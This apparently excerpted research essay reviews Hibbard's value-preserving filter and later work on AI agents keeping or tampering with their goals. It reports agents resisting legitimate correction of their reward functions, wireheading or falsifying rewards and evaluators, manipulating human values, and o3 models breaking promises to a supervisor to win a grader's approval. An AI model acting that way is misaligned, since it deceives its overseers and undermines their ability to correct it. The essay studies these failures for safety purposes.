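Hibbard's filter protects people only while the agent keeps it. Hibbard proved that an ideal agent would keep its utility function, but the proof depends on four assumptions that don't hold for his self-modeling agent. Later theorists proved stronger results, mostly about agents that tamper with their own programs or rewards. Experiments on language models show that training can teach a system to pursue its grader's approval even when that means doing the task worse, but none of these experiments tests Hibbard's design.

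### What Hibbard could prove

To study whether an agent would rewrite itself, Hibbard describes one whose policy π picks two things at each step: an action, and the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that leaves itself alone picks π again. The value of a policy is then

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

v(π, ha) = sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

where a′ and π′ are the action and the successor that π picks after history h. The optimal agent, π*, picks the pair with the highest value, and it switches to a new policy only for a strict improvement. Proposition 8.1 in Hibbard's book, which he first published in 2012, states that this agent never switches.

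The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history another policy has a strictly higher value than π*. A policy's value after an action is an average over the observations that may follow, so the other policy must have a higher value after at least one of them. Since the two policies share the same history, they have the same present utility, and the advantage must come from the next pair of action and successor. But π* already picks the best pair available, so no other policy can have an advantage.

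Hibbard's harsher version of the filter, for agents that plan ahead, is part of an ordinary utility function, so by the proposition an ideal agent would keep the filter, including its faults. If the filter penalised schooling, for example, the agent would have no motive to correct it.

The self-modeling agent is not ideal in this sense. Hibbard lists the four assumptions it breaks and offers a partial answer to each.

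| The proof assumes that the agent | The self-modeling agent | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | Only approximates this, with limited computing power | Estimate the errors, and let the agent act only when they are below a set threshold |
| Values actions by following its own policy into the future | Learns values from past scores | The success of the Atari player suggests that learned values can be accurate |
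| Meets the environment only through observations and actions | Runs on hardware that the environment can alter | Put significant resources into defending it |
| Never chooses at random | Sometimes chooses at random, so that rivals can't predict it | It does so only when that raises expected utility |

Hibbard wants the agent to protect itself, including its hardware, only when that serves its utility function, because an agent with a built-in drive to protect itself might treat people as threats and disable them as a precaution.

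Hibbard doubts that anyone can prove that an agent in the real world will keep to its designers' intentions. An AI that acted only on logical proofs would face the same difficulty, because its proofs about the world would depend on an approximate model. So he proposes that designers estimate the probability of failure and try to reduce it. They would release the agent only when the estimated errors in its world model and utility function were small enough. They would also run it in a simulated world and wait until the run had ended to examine the future it produced there, so that the agent couldn't bribe its testers.

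Both checks depend on the learned world model, so they and the filter could all miss a new drug whose effects the model can't predict. The simulation should be better at exposing faults that the model represents correctly, such as an agent that closes schools.

Hibbard says he has "an ethical obligation" to point out that his proposal is complex. He counts eight parts, expects errors in a proposal this complex, and calls the prospects of proving its ethical properties "very low".

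### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found a weakness in Hibbard's proposition. Because he assumed that the agent changes only for a strict improvement, he had shown only that *some* optimal policy leaves itself alone. Another policy might look equally good to the agent and still rewrite it. They compared three kinds of agent:

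- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to give itself a utility function that returns 1 for everything.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions whatever it does to itself. It calculates the same value for a harmless rewrite and a disastrous one, so it may damage itself by accident.
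- A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present utility function and predicts what its modified self would do.

Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for the realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties. They also pointed out that Hibbard's proposition holds for ignorant agents, so an agent can satisfy it and still be unsafe.

The self-modeling agent is closest to the realistic agent, since its scores use its earlier values and reflect the effects of any change to itself. But it must learn those effects from experience, whereas the theorem assumes the agent knows them in advance.

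A realistic agent also protects its utility function from its own designers. If that function is supposed to change as the agent learns, the agent has a motive to modify itself so that it no longer learns. Armstrong's cake example led to the same conclusion about Hibbard's agent.

The theorem also does not protect the people who judge an AI. In the paper's running example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone, but it may still alter the chess program to make it report wins. The theorem covers only what the agent does to itself, and human judges, like the chess program, are outside the agent.

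### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, addressed tampering with the reward signal. Their agent treats reward as evidence about a person's true utility function, which it doesn't know. For each state s that it could reach, it makes two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r there, and C(r | s) is the probability that the person's true utility function gives s the value r. The two agree as long as nothing interferes with the reward. If the agent had fixed its sensor to read 1, it would be certain of observing 1 but not certain that the person valued the state at 1. The agent may take only actions for which

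B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward and every state that might follow.

Their example is a chess player that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to the person valuing a loss at −1 and 1/3 to the person valuing it at +1, while the neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward to 1, because observing that reward would make it certain that the person likes losing, and so it expects a utility of 1. With the restriction, losing has an expected utility of (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

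Everitt and Hutter proved that the restricted agent has no incentive to falsify its reward, but only for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The designers also need to supply some states in which they know the reward is genuine.

The restriction applies before the agent acts, so it could prevent a first act of corruption that Hibbard's filter would catch only afterwards. It might also cover people whose values have been altered, if designers treated their new ratings as false evidence of what they originally valued. But the agent would then also have to treat ratings changed by schooling as false evidence, a fault the filter shares.

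Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues showed in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that treating reward as evidence isn't enough by itself. They distinguished the true reward of a state from the reward the agent observes there, and defined an agent's regret as how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the world in advance. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

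The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which a state with true reward r has 1 − r instead, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore acts the same way in both worlds. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. For example, a household robot gets full reward for standing in the shower because doing so short-circuits its reward sensor. Without further information, it can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

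Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by letting the agent move freely, making high rewards common and allowing as few as two corrupt states. An agent that used the observed reward as evidence about the true reward could still do almost as badly as possible. With ten states at risk of corruption, its worst-case regret was 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1.

"Decoupled" feedback does help. It lets the agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another. If at most q states corrupt the feedback, a majority vote among reports from more than 2q states gives a state's true reward. A report from one state known to be safe is also enough. In either case, the agent's average regret falls to zero over time.

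Hibbard's judges supply roughly this kind of feedback, since they rate a future they are not living in. The people alive before the agent starts to act are his equivalent of a safe state. But his judges change over time, so once the agent has permanently altered the population, every later set of judges is corrupt, and a majority vote among the sets would eventually give the wrong result.

### Scoring the future by today's standard

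*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compared several remedies in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the rewards directly.

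| How the agent scores the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward function is in force at each later time | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| By the current function, allowing for how later changes would affect its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By the current function, ignoring how later changes would affect its behaviour | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and collects diamonds |
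| By the function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row protects its current standard from legitimate updates, which is the problem Hibbard feared would arise with judges from a single date. The agent in the third row accepts the correction because it plans as if its current standard would always guide its actions.

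The approach in the last row offers a way out of Hibbard's dilemma. The judges would be people as they would have become without the agent's influence. Their values could develop, and the agent couldn't get better ratings by changing the real people's values. But the agent would have to work out how people would have developed in a history that never happened. It might also disregard a real change of mind, including one that came from schooling it had provided.

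The guarantees in this paper depend on assumptions that people do not meet. One is that the reward function can't directly affect the rest of the world. This is plausible for a program on a protected computer, but people's values affect the world by guiding what they do. If today's judges hate traffic, the agent could improve the future they will rate by making everyone lose interest in travel. It would then have a reason to alter people even though it couldn't alter its judges. Hibbard relies on the judges to notice such a change and dislike it, but they may notice only that there is less traffic.

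### People whose values change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied a version of the problem that involves people. In their model, a person's "cognitive state" can change over time, including through the AI's actions, and the designers have to decide which state's preferences count.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, its total is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three, so it will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

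Scoring everything by Bob's *initial* preferences prevents this if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one, and if he loses interest, it converts him back. Using initial preferences can even give the AI a reason to change a person. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

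Hibbard's filter would reject the first exposure if Bob is uninterested. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it would allow further exposures, just as it allows later doses of a drug.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing whose preferences count. Some allow influence that people wouldn't want, and others are so cautious that the AI can hardly act. One of the cautious rules lets the AI act only if every possible version of the person would be at least as well satisfied as if it did nothing, which in Bob's case means it can't act at all. Hibbard's filter is not among the eight, but it makes both kinds of mistake, since it would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist and close the school.

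They also found that changing the characters in an example, but not the mathematics, could turn objectionable influence into influence that seems desirable. Hibbard's conditions therefore can't separate schooling from manipulation unless a designer adds some judgement about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

### Experiments on language models

Companies commonly train chatbots on human judgements of their answers. Carroll and colleagues argue that this can reward a model for winning over the judges by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Such influence is the closest current parallel to corrupting a human reward generator. The two experiments below study simpler cases, in which the reward comes from a program or from the model itself.

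Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. Some versions received an external score as their reward. Others also graded their own answers, but the grade didn't affect the reward. A third group received their own grades as the reward.

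On summaries, Llama's reward in the third group rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 with external scoring. Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the excess was ordinary overconfidence. The excess was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. A model can also learn the task while inflating its grades, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where its accuracy reached 0.75.

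This experiment is closer to the delusion box than to brain surgery, because the model could set its reward by writing a high number and had no judge to influence. The results support keeping the source of reward out of the agent's direct control, which Hibbard's design does by relying on people's ratings. They don't show whether a model would make the effort to change those people.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether models follow their grader when it disagrees with their developers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities training run with no safety training, and further trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They taught the models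 these beliefs through training because a model might recognise a statement in its instructions as a test.

Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from later in training, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards what the grader supposedly rewarded by 33 points on average, and by 86 points in versions trained to cheat for reward.

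The researchers changed these models' beliefs about their grader, and the models adjusted their behaviour to match. They didn't alter the grader itself. Hibbard's agent is meant to adjust its behaviour in this way, since it consults simulated judges and acts to get their approval. The experiment therefore illustrates what can go wrong when an AI seeks the wrong judge's approval, which supports Hibbard's concern with who the judges are. It does not test his method of choosing them, because o3 had neither judges from an earlier time nor a filter on its past actions.

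### The paper's reception

The later theory builds more on Hibbard's 2012 work than on the 2015 paper. Everitt and Hutter cite his article on model-based utility functions but not the 2015 paper, which had appeared the year before and dealt with a closely related problem. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call the 2012 idea "creative" but note that Hibbard showed only how it solves the delusion box problem in specific cases. They also thank him for discussions. Africa and Ting cite a 2014 article he wrote with Muehlhauser, but not the 2015 paper. The most direct response on record is still Fallenstein's discussion with him at his poster.

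In 2019 Hibbard compared his AGI-12 paper, which introduced the two-stage design, with *Human Compatible*, a book the computer scientist Stuart Russell published that year. Russell later co-wrote the study of Bob and Derek with Carroll and colleagues. It cites his book for the argument that an AI built simply to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.
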